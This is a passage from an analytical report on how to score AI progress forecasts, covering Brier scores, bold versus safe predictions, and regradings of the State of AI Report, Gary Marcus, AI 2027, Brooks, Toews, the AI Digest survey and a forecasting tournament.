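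Clement and Tse's result also doesn't show that analysts would improve by being bolder, since good analysts may have more reason to disagree with the consensus. The evidence on herding is also mixed. *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy* (2021) cites three studies in which herding improved forecast quality.

A dissenting forecast can be useful even if it is inaccurate. On any one question, the Brier score of a crowd's average forecast equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. If two crowds have equally accurate members, the crowd whose members disagree more therefore has the more accurate average forecast.

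Suppose four people give an event a 10% chance, a fifth says 60%, and the true chance is 20%. The fifth forecast is much further from the true chance than the others, but it raises the crowd's average from 10% to exactly 20%. With these forecasts, the dissenter improves the average if the true chance is above 15%, but gets a better expected score than the other four only if it is above 35%.

A grader could measure this contribution by scoring the crowd's average with and without each member, but ranking people by the result would be a mistake because it would encourage the kind of exaggeration that makes individual forecasts hard to use. For example, someone who believes the chance is 20% and knows that the other four forecasters will say 10% should say 60%, because that brings the average to 20%.

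Exaggeration can even make a simple average of forecasts more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the average of forecasts distorted by a contest was more accurate than the average of honest ones. The growth example shows why. If the economy is going to grow by 4% and many forecasters' private evidence averages 4%, their honest forecasts still average only 3%, because each forecaster also gives weight to the shared expectation of 2%. Their contest forecasts average 3.24%, which is closer. But Witkowski and colleagues add that methods which collect honest forecasts and then correct the average have consistently outperformed simple averaging in practice, so there is little reason to encourage exaggeration.

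### Tetlock's answers to experts' complaints

Forecasters who score badly often say that their questions were unusually hard, or that they had good reasons to prefer one kind of mistake over another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested these defenses in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Starting in 1988, Tetlock collected about 80,000 predictions from nearly 300 experts, mostly political scientists, about political and economic developments in dozens of countries. The experts took part anonymously, which reduced any incentive to impress an audience. He told Freakonomics that they did slightly better than random guessing but, for the most part, slightly worse than a rule that extrapolated from the current situation. They were also overconfident. In the book, he calls experts who explain events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas "foxes". He found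 that the hedgehogs forecast worse.

One complaint was that some forecasters had harder questions than others. Tetlock himself says that Scandinavian politics is a lot easier to predict than Middle Eastern politics, so raw scores would favor an expert on Sweden. He therefore used base rates to adjust the scores for how predictable the outcomes were.

Another complaint was that some errors matter more than others. An expert might knowingly overstate the risk of a war, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed warning. Tetlock therefore reduced the penalty for mistakes in the direction an expert considered safer.

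The effect of such a change can be large. Suppose a grader multiplies the Brier penalty by k if the event happens and leaves it unchanged if it does not. For an event with probability q, the forecast with the best expected score is then

kq/(kq + 1 − q).

With q = 10% and k = 9, the best forecast to report is 50%. An expert who believed the chance of war was 10%, but thought missing a war was nine times as bad as a false alarm, could therefore have reasonably said 50%, and would look badly overconfident under the ordinary Brier score.

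Tetlock's adjustments for harder questions and a preference for false alarms narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it, so these factors explained only some of the hedgehogs' poor results.

The same adjustments could be useful for AI predictions, since somebody who warns of a serious accident may also prefer false alarms to missed warnings. But the forecaster would have to state that preference beforehand, because a grader who chooses k after seeing the outcome can excuse almost any failed warning. Asking for an honest probability and letting readers decide how much protection a 10% risk justifies would be better still.

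### When a miss is informative

Benaich and his co-authors defend bold predictions that fail. In the State of AI Report's audit of its record, they explain that most of their predictions concern events with low base rates, then add that they "prefer calls that are wrong in an informative way".

These two aims conflict. The information in an outcome, measured in bits, is the negative logarithm of the probability that people gave it. If outsiders gave an event a 5% chance and it does not happen, they learn only 0.07 bits. If they gave it a 95% chance, they learn 4.3 bits from its failure. People therefore usually learn very little about the world when a long shot fails, much less than when something everybody expected fails.

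Readers can still learn from a failed long shot about the reasoning behind it. By Bayes' rule, a miss makes the forecaster's theory less likely to be right, but readers can work out how much less only if the forecaster stated the theory and the probability in advance.

Some of the State of AI Report's misses partly meet this standard. Benaich and his co-authors say their worst recent miss was predicting that investment in humanoid robots would trail off without "product-market fit" (strong demand for a product). The prediction included a reason as well as an event, so its failure is evidence against the idea that investors would soon lose patience with robots that few customers wanted. Anybody can check the investment figures.

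Their general diagnosis of the misses is harder to check. They blame bad timing, underestimating the power of a popular story in capital markets, and picking the right trend but the wrong company. The first and third causes leave the author's view of the world largely intact, since the trend was real and only the date or the company was wrong. An author can describe almost any failed prediction about a growing technology as early, and may sincerely believe it because of hindsight bias.

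In 2023, for example, the forecasters predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single AI model within a year. They graded the prediction as a miss, and now say it came true later. Whether this was a small error in timing or a serious one depends on what they expected for the following years, which they did not say. If they had given a 40% chance by October 2024, 70% by October 2025 and 90% by October 2026, a grader could have scored each date separately, and readers would not have to rely on the forecasters' explanation.

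An informative miss should also change what the forecaster predicts next. Benaich and his co-authors say they are usually weakest at predicting specific transactions, such as chip company mergers that never closed. If they have learned from these misses, they should now give similar deals lower probabilities. Readers can see whether later lists contain fewer such predictions, but without published probabilities they cannot tell whether the forecasters are less confident in those that remain.

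## What the annual lists show once boldness is counted

The State of AI Report's 2025 list is the easiest annual list to regrade, because outsiders put probabilities on its predictions in the month it appeared. Benaich (2025) published the list in *State of AI Report 2025* on October 9, 2025, and its predictions cover the following twelve months. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* then reported the odds that two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5-Pro and Anthropic's Sonnet, gave each prediction. It also included the commentator's own estimates for most of the predictions and early Manifold prices for five.

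### The 2025 list and its baselines

The table lists the predictions, slightly shortened, with their published verdicts. The last column gives the range of all the October 2025 estimates.

| Prediction | Verdict | GPT-5-Pro | Sonnet | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A major retailer reports over 5% of online sales from checkout by AI agents, as spending on agent advertising hits $5 billion | Miss | 18% | 8% | 8–25% |
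| A major AI lab goes back to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration | Hit | 22% | 25% | 15–25% |
| Open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Partial | 36% | 15% | 15–60% |
| A deepfake or agent-driven cyberattack triggers the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | Partial | 25% | 12% | 12–25% |
| A video game generated in real time becomes the year's most-watched title on Twitch | Miss | 14% | 3% | 3–14% |
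| "AI neutrality" emerges as a foreign policy doctrine, as some nations cannot develop their own AI | Miss | 25% | 20% | 20–29% |
| A film made with significant use of AI wins major audience praise and sparks a backlash | Partial | 68% | 55% | 55–80% |
| A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard | Hit | 74% | 60% | 34–74% |
| Local opposition to data centers takes the US by storm and sways certain midterm or gubernatorial elections in 2026 | Partial | 23% | 18% | 15–41% |
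| Trump issues an order banning state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial | 5% (illustrative) | 5% (illustrative) | No estimate for this wording |

The last prediction needs an illustrative baseline because the recorded odds, from 19% to 35%, were for a looser version in which Trump only had to issue an unconstitutional order. The Supreme Court clause was probably in the original, since *Summary of Current AI Status in 2025 and Predictions for 2026* (2025), a blog post dated October 12, already mentions the court. If an order had a 35% chance, and the court had a one-in-seven chance of striking it down within the year, the chance of both was 5%. Even 5% may be too high, because cases reach the Supreme Court slowly.

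The difference in wording mattered a great deal to traders. Manifold's *SOAI#10* used the looser wording, and its price rose from 19% to 82% after Trump signed an order in December 2025. One trader wrote that the order was "unambiguously" aimed at banning state AI legislation. Benaich and his co-authors still graded the prediction as partial. State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* explains that half of the prediction came true within two months and the other half was left to the courts.

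With the last prediction set at 5%, GPT-5-Pro's probabilities add up to 3.1 expected hits and Sonnet's to 2.2. The actual count of two is close to the totals implied by the two models' estimates. GPT-5-Pro gave seven of the ten predictions a chance of 25% or less, so this was a bold list, and its 20% hit rate is much less embarrassing than it looks next to the previous year's 50%.

### What the list earns at 50%, 60% and 80%

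The list can have a respectable number of hits and still have gained nothing over the baseline, because the gain also depends on how confident Benaich and his co-authors were. They stated no probabilities, so the next table applies each of three assumed probabilities to all ten predictions. Each cell gives the total gain in bits against the two AI models, with the lower result first.

| Treatment of the partials | List scored at 50% | List scored at 60% | List scored at 80% |
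|---|---|---|---|
| All five count as misses | −4.8 to −3.3 | −6.9 to −5.4 | −14.1 to −12.5 |
| Three count as hits | −1.8 to −0.4 | −2.1 to −0.7 | −5.0 to −3.7 |
| Each counts as half a hit | +0.4 to +0.9 | −0.2 to +0.3 | −3.9 to −3.3 |
| All five count as hits | +4.0 to +6.7 | +4.9 to +7.6 | +4.8 to +7.5 |

On the strict reading, the list scores worse than both models at all three probabilities. It also scores worse in the second row, which counts as correct the three partials that a generous grader might have passed, those on scientific discovery, the film and data centers.

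The small gains from half credit come from a flaw in the method. At 50%, the list earns about 1.2 bits from half credit on the Supreme Court prediction alone, because the grader gives credit for Trump's order against a baseline that also required the ruling. Without those 1.2 bits, the list would be behind both models. The clear gain in the last row is indefensible because it depends on credit for a Supreme Court ruling that never came and an emergency debate that no attack triggered.

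Under strict grading, any single probability applied to all ten predictions would have lost bits. Even 20%, which a grader could choose only after seeing two hits out of ten, would have lost between 0.5 and 2.1 bits. Both models did better by giving different predictions different probabilities, with at least 60% for the Chinese lab and 14% or less for the Twitch game. A list without probabilities doesn't distinguish between the two. Benaich and his co-authors may well have done so privately. If so, the flat probabilities understate what they knew, and they could have shown it by publishing a probability for each prediction.

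The Manifold prices deserve little weight as a baseline because they come from thin trading after the list came out. Four are from markets that match the predictions' wording: 60% for the scientific discovery, 29% for AI neutrality, 34% for the Chinese lab and 41% for data centers. With partials counted as misses, the list roughly ties the market if each prediction is assigned a 50% probability, gaining 0.1 bits. It loses 0.6 bits at 60% and 3.2 bits at 80%.

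Ten outcomes are too few to settle much. If GPT-5-Pro's probabilities were correct and the events independent, the number of hits would vary by about 1.3 either way. The safest reading is that the 2025 list gives no sign its authors knew more than a well-informed outsider with access to an AI model, and that if they had been 80% sure of each prediction, the list would count heavily against them.

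### Three verdicts that move the score

Both hits are open to doubt. The open-source hit scored the most, 1.0 to 1.2 bits at 50%, and the commentator had given it only a 15% chance, asking which lab would do such a thing. But its verdict is one of the weakest, because the scorecard contains no evidence of the motive that the prediction specified.

The Chinese prediction was graded a hit because Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, took a first place in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. But before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had set a stricter standard. A win had to cover broad capability and survive routine updates of the leaderboard, and "a narrow subtask win" would not count.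 Front-end coding looks like a narrow subtask, and even by the published justification, Kimi led on one task leaderboard and not overall. By the report's own standard, the prediction should have been graded a partial. Its original wording asked only for "a major leaderboard", which is easier to satisfy.

This downgrade would improve the list's score at 50%. Both AI models had given the event more than a 50% chance, so a list that gave it 50% loses 0.3 to 0.6 bits relative to them if the event happens and gains if it doesn't.

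The grade for the data center prediction could move the other way. It was graded partial on October 8, before the November 3 elections. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centers. Democrats who had taken hard lines against data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the governor-elect of Texas had called for a moratorium and the senator-elect for an end to the sales tax exemption for data centers.

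Whether the issue *swayed* an election is harder to establish. According to the same Associated Press story, it was not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats were winning widely for other reasons. The best evidence is that Clayton Tucker, the new Texas agriculture commissioner, called his pledge to fight data centers critical to his victory. But winning candidates are not neutral judges of why they won, and his race, though part of the midterms, was not for governor. Counting the prediction as a hit is defensible given the word "certain". That would raise the strict score at 50% to between −2.7 and −1.6 bits, which is still a loss.

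A looser version of the prediction would clearly have come true. The launch essay, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025*, shortened it to "Datacenter NIMBYism hits US elections", and that happened within a month of publication. State of AI Report's *AI Infrastructure Is Becoming Local Politics* describes data centers as a central issue in Virginia's 2025 race for governor and in Georgia's elections for utility regulators. A forecaster who had predicted only this would deserve less credit, because outsiders would have given it a much higher chance.

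The retail prediction was a clear miss, but half of it could never be properly graded. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* acknowledges that no public tracker of spending on agent advertising exists. The prediction's 5% threshold applied to purchases that an agent completes, which were still a tiny share. A careless grader could have compared that threshold with another figure in the piece, an estimate by the software company Salesforce that AI and agents influenced about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion.

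### Results by year and by topic

No comparable set of outside odds exists for the earlier lists, so for those years only the verdicts are available.

| List | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
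| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The table can't establish a trend, although the strict rate seems to decline after 2019. If every prediction since 2018 had the same 48% chance of being a hit, luck would produce differences between years at least this large more often than not. The best year, 2019, had only six predictions, including the very safe one about self-driving mileage.

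The State of AI Report also breaks down its 2018–2024 lists by topic.

| Topic | With half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Media | 67% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
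| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

These rows cover 57 of the 59 predictions graded by then. The other two, a hit and a miss, are in the scorecard's "talent" and "tools" categories.

Benaich and his co-authors conclude that they predict technical progress and AI companies' behavior better than deals and government decisions. The figures give this some support. Industry and research together had 16 full hits out of 26, while hardware, geopolitics and investment had 5 out of 16. But policy predictions are also about governments, and at 67% they did slightly better than research. The two groups also look natural mainly in hindsight.

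The percentages for individual topics are sensitive to how single predictions are graded and labelled. In a topic with four predictions, turning one miss into a hit raises the rate by 25 points. The topic labels are also debatable. The 2018 prediction about Taiwanese chips and the trade war counts as hardware, although it could as easily be geopolitics, and the failed prediction about investment in humanoid robots counts as industry. If the robot prediction moved to investment, industry would rise to 83% and investment would fall to 30%.

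The six doubtful verdicts matter more for research because they include four of its nine hits: the ImageNet model, the ten-trillion-parameter model, the training data prediction about Chinchilla, and the game-playing agents. If those four became partials, the research rate would drop from 63% to 50%. If they became misses, it would drop to 38%, the same as geopolitics and investment.

Adding the 2025 list narrows the spread. Industry falls to 68% and geopolitics rises to 43%, while research stays at about 64%.

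Even reliable percentages would not show where the forecasters have the most skill, because topics also differ in boldness. The industry hits include the mileage prediction and a prediction that a large company outside the biggest technology firms would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning. The investment and hardware misses include predictions of $5 billion in European acquisitions and a $500 billion market value for the chip equipment maker ASML, which was worth about $165 billion a year later. The table does show that when Benaich and his co-authors predicted that a specific kind of deal would close within a year, they were usually wrong.

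### Gary Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus's list for 2025 is at the other end of the scale. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus made 25 predictions, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In the seventeenth high-confidence item, he stood by three predictions he had made shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, so he counted those three as one. He later counted 16 predictions as correct but did not give a verdict for each item.

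Many of the 17 predictions were close to certain. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over generative AI would continue throughout the year, that hallucinations (false statements by AI models) and reasoning errors would persist, and that the government institutes that study AI safety would have little legal authority. He also predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce and that driverless cars would be limited to a modest number of cities. Few informed people in January 2025 would have bet against any of these. Several of the predictions also have no threshold for judging them, such as the claim that unreliability "will continue to haunt generative AI", which a critic could probably make in any year.

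Four predictions were more open to dispute: that there would be no artificial general intelligence in 2025, that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped" but far from reliable, that profits from AI models would be modest or nonexistent, and that no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

Marcus defends these claims by arguing that they look safe only in retrospect. He opened the list with Elon Musk's April 2024 guess that AI smarter than any one human would probably exist around the end of 2025. When he repeated the prediction about general intelligence for 2026, Marcus wrote that few people would now disagree in public, but that "just a few months ago the world was rather different". Other people's failed predictions give his argument some support. Toews, who writes Radical Ventures' yearly list, predicted that agents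 that use the web would go mainstream in 2025, and later marked himself wrong. The LessWrong writer jessicata, who collects AI predictions each year, lists other failed predictions. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have general intelligence, by his own definition, by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

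But the most vocal optimists are a poor sample of informed outsiders because, as jessicata notes, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. If Marcus put the chance of no general intelligence at 95%, his prediction scores 0.9 bits against a 50% baseline taken from Musk's "probably", but zero against ordinary informed opinion if that was also at 95%.

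To illustrate how the whole set might score, suppose "high confidence" means 95%, and outsiders gave the same probability to the thirteen safer items but 75% to each of the four disputed ones. The thirteen then add nothing to Marcus's score, whether or not they came true. He gains 1.4 bits if all four disputed predictions were right, and loses 1.3 if his one failure was among the four. Both amounts are small compared with the 3.6 bits from a single correct prediction made at 60% against a baseline of 5%. Sixteen out of seventeen is therefore good evidence of calibration but weak evidence of foresight.

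Outsiders have graded few of these predictions. jessicata judged the one about the Brundage tasks correct, although a commenter thought that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably do one of the tasks, which was to write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Even if it could, the prediction would still be correct, because its limit was four solved tasks.

The tally leaves out the eight medium- and low-confidence predictions, which would make a better test of calibration. One medium-confidence prediction was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose to $500 billion. A low-confidence prediction, of a large-scale cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part, may have come closer. Radical Ventures cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to hack into selected organizations, though it is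 arguable whether this was "large-scale". If Marcus attached a percentage to each tier and graded all three, readers could see whether his confidence matches how often he is right.

### AI 2027 and the measure of pace

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made much bolder claims. It describes month by month, with figures, how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, two of its authors graded the part that covered 2025 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They compared how fast each quantity had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario. A pace of 1 means on schedule, 2 means twice as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

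OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months. Dividing two months by six gives a pace about a third of the scenario's. A hit-or-miss grader would have recorded only a miss in June, just as if the valuation had collapsed.

Other quantities moved at very different speeds. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was roughly 0.65 times as fast as in the scenario. In a later note, they reported that a preliminary analysis with more data, as of July 2026, gave about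 0.75. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find widespread use.

The measure records the size and direction of an error, so it can be used to adjust predictions for later years, which a list of hits and misses cannot. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At a pace of 0.65, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 0.75, between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and correcting for this moved their February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

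The single number depends on how the grader combines the parts. Averaging over categories of prediction gave between 0.58 and 0.66, while individual predictions had a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories, which gave the less flattering result. One component varies even more, depending on which forecast it is compared with. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

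Pace also lacks a baseline, so a scenario with a pace of 0.65 could be the best forecast available or worse than a cautious guess. Suppose a skeptic had predicted half the scenario's speed for every quantity. At a pace of 0.65, progress was 1.3 times as fast as the skeptic predicted, and the scenario was too fast by a factor of 1.54, so the skeptic was closer. At 0.75, the factors are 1.5 for the skeptic and 1.33 for the scenario, so the scenario was closer. The July update is therefore large enough to change which forecast was more accurate.

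Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey of forecasters about 2025 that allows a real comparison for two of the quantities. The respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' total revenue by about half, while the scenario's figure for OpenAI was only a tenth too low. The bold forecast was clearly better on revenue, which a grader who looked only at the average pace would miss.

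### Brooks, Toews and the Ledger

The roboticist Rodney Brooks also grades himself by dates, over a much longer period. On January 1, 2018, he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen by a given year, no earlier than a given year, or not in his lifetime. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) marks the predictions whose dates have passed as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has never changed the original text.

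He judges that, overall, he was "a little too optimistic", although he thinks many readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic. If he is right about those readers, he was bold in the direction that events then took, which is worth more than a high hit rate. But he bases this on his memory of the mood at the time, and recorded odds from 2018 would be much better evidence.

"No earlier than" predictions need particular care. Brooks wrote in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and large language models won general acceptance as that thing in 2023. It was a striking call, but it would also have been true if nothing had arrived until 2040. Such a prediction is bolder the later its date. Brooks also describes a prediction he left off his list, which authors rarely do. He nearly predicted the year in which Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had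 no expertise in its price.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) explains that the dates are getting sparser and that he will replace his long tables of dated predictions with five new ones for the decade to 2036. These are about the direction of a field and will be harder to grade. One is that language models able to explain which data led to their outputs "will be key" to good uses of them.

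Toews marked five of his ten predictions for 2025 right and five wrong, with no category for partials. He marked one near miss wrong, a prediction that robotaxis would take at least 10% of the ride-hailing market in five large American cities. Waymo had 24%, 16% and 13% in three cities but only 8% and 6% in two others. The State of AI Report would probably have called this a partial.

His correct predictions tend to be worded more vaguely than his wrong ones. He was right that "major progress" would be made on AI systems that build better AI systems, although he adds that no one had yet got this to work. He was wrong that Meta would charge for its Llama models, a claim anyone can check. The main exception is his correct prediction of a messy falling-out between Trump and Musk, which is a definite event. His boldest correct prediction was that several serious efforts to put data centers in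 space would take shape. He says it was ridiculed more than any of his other predictions, but within a year Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin were all pursuing the idea. If outsiders gave it 10% and he gave it 60%, it earned 2.6 bits, enough to offset two equally bold misses.

His 2026 list will be easier to score because each prediction has a market in which traders have already estimated its probability. Manifold's market on *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common*, for example, has stood at 63%. Like the State of AI markets, these markets all resolve according to the author's own verdicts.

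Unlike Brooks and Toews, who chose their own predictions, the website AI Forecast Ledger chooses other people's. As of September 4, 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, one of which had come true, and six open ones. The correct forecast was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete; Musk predicted AI smarter than any human; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code; and Sam Altman predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

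The Ledger's procedure is good in that each claim has a written test and dated evidence, and two AI models check verdicts without seeing each other's. But it logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and a prediction is usually loud because it is extreme. Its 20% success rate is therefore weak evidence about AI forecasters in general, and with only five cases it is imprecise even for the loud ones.

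Hindsight may also have affected the choice. The Ledger added Hinton's 2016 remark in June 2026, long after the deadline, and people quote it largely because it failed. The test is debatable too. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger graded whether AI had displaced radiologists, whose number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth refutes the advice about training, but it does not show whether the software read scans better.

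Three of the Ledger's four misses, on radiologists, agents and superhuman AI, are also hits on Marcus's list, because he predicted the opposite. So his 94% and the Ledger's 20% largely count the same events, and they are not independent evidence that he is a good forecaster and the others are bad ones.

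## Who has predicted AI progress well: surveys, tournaments and platforms

In surveys and forecasting tournaments, many people give numerical answers to the same questions, which is rare in annual lists. A grader can therefore compare their forecasts directly, without first estimating what outsiders expected.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. The questions covered five benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models, the revenue of three AI companies, and public concern about technology (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

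The participants were an unrepresentative sample of informed opinion. Epoch AI, a research institute that helped analyze the results, reports that AI Digest recruited most of them through X and its own newsletter. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

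The table compares the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The last column shows how many of these intervals contained the result.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
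| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

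The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which makes the forecast almost 13 points too low.

The largest error was on revenue, and the organizers caused part of it. Their starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true year-end total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct starting figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The organizers also understated the best Cybench score, giving 35% because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

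Across all seven questions, 77% of the 906 intervals contained the result, close to the intended 80%. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than the number of intervals suggests, because they concerned only seven results. A different result on one question could have changed whether dozens of intervals were correct.

Three questions about OpenAI's risk ratings also resolved, all as yes. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Against a baseline of 50%, the three forecasts lose a total of 0.1 bits. The third resolution is debatable because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave that question unresolved. Without that question, the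 forecasts gain a total of 0.6 bits.

### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was still open, and reported a score of 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 10% among people who had already answered, so o3 had beaten it before the year began. The median rose to about 50% among those who answered after the announcement. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined forecasts from the first group, which were generally much too low, with forecasts from the second, which were generally somewhat too high.

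People who answered late also had an advantage in the ranking. AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives some of its staff's ranks in a post called *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 overall, but 8th out of the 138 who answered before o3. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall, and 8th out of the 275 who answered after it. The post names only staff who agreed to share their forecasts, so it may leave out others who did badly.

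Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third overall. Her rank is more impressive because she answered on December 13, about a week before o3 was announced. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says she overestimated public concern and progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast was $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She first suspected that she had forecast the whole year's revenue, when the question asked for December's revenue times twelve. Then she realized that she must have multiplied the organizers' outdated starting figure by the growth she expected. The mistake cannot have hurt her rank much, since about half of the respondents forecast $16 billion or less.

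Cotra's predictions for 2026 will be easier to grade than most annual lists because she attached probabilities to them. She is about 80% sure of each of ten claims about what AI will or won't be able to do by the end of the year. She thinks it will be able to organize a child's birthday party, for instance, but not a wedding with 100 guests. If she is well calibrated, about two of the ten claims will be wrong. Her median forecast for three AI companies' combined annualized revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, which already looks too low because two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had together reached $100 billion by July.

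### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A longer test began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts made between June and October of that year by 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

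The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. Three are scores that AI models reached on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The last column is this report's own calculation. It treats each outcome as a yes-or-no event and uses the superforecasters as the baseline.

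| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | +1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | +1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | +1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | +1.9 bits |
| Average probability, total gain | 24.6% | 9.7% | +6.0 bits |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. But all four outcomes were advances, so anyone who expected faster progress in general would have scored better on them. If the superforecasters had tripled the odds they gave every outcome, their probabilities would have been 24%, 19%, 43% and 7%, close to the experts', and the experts' lead would have shrunk from 6.0 bits to 0.7. The experts seem to have known that AI would advance faster than the superforecasters thought, but these four questions provide little evidence that they also knew which tests AI would do well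 on first.

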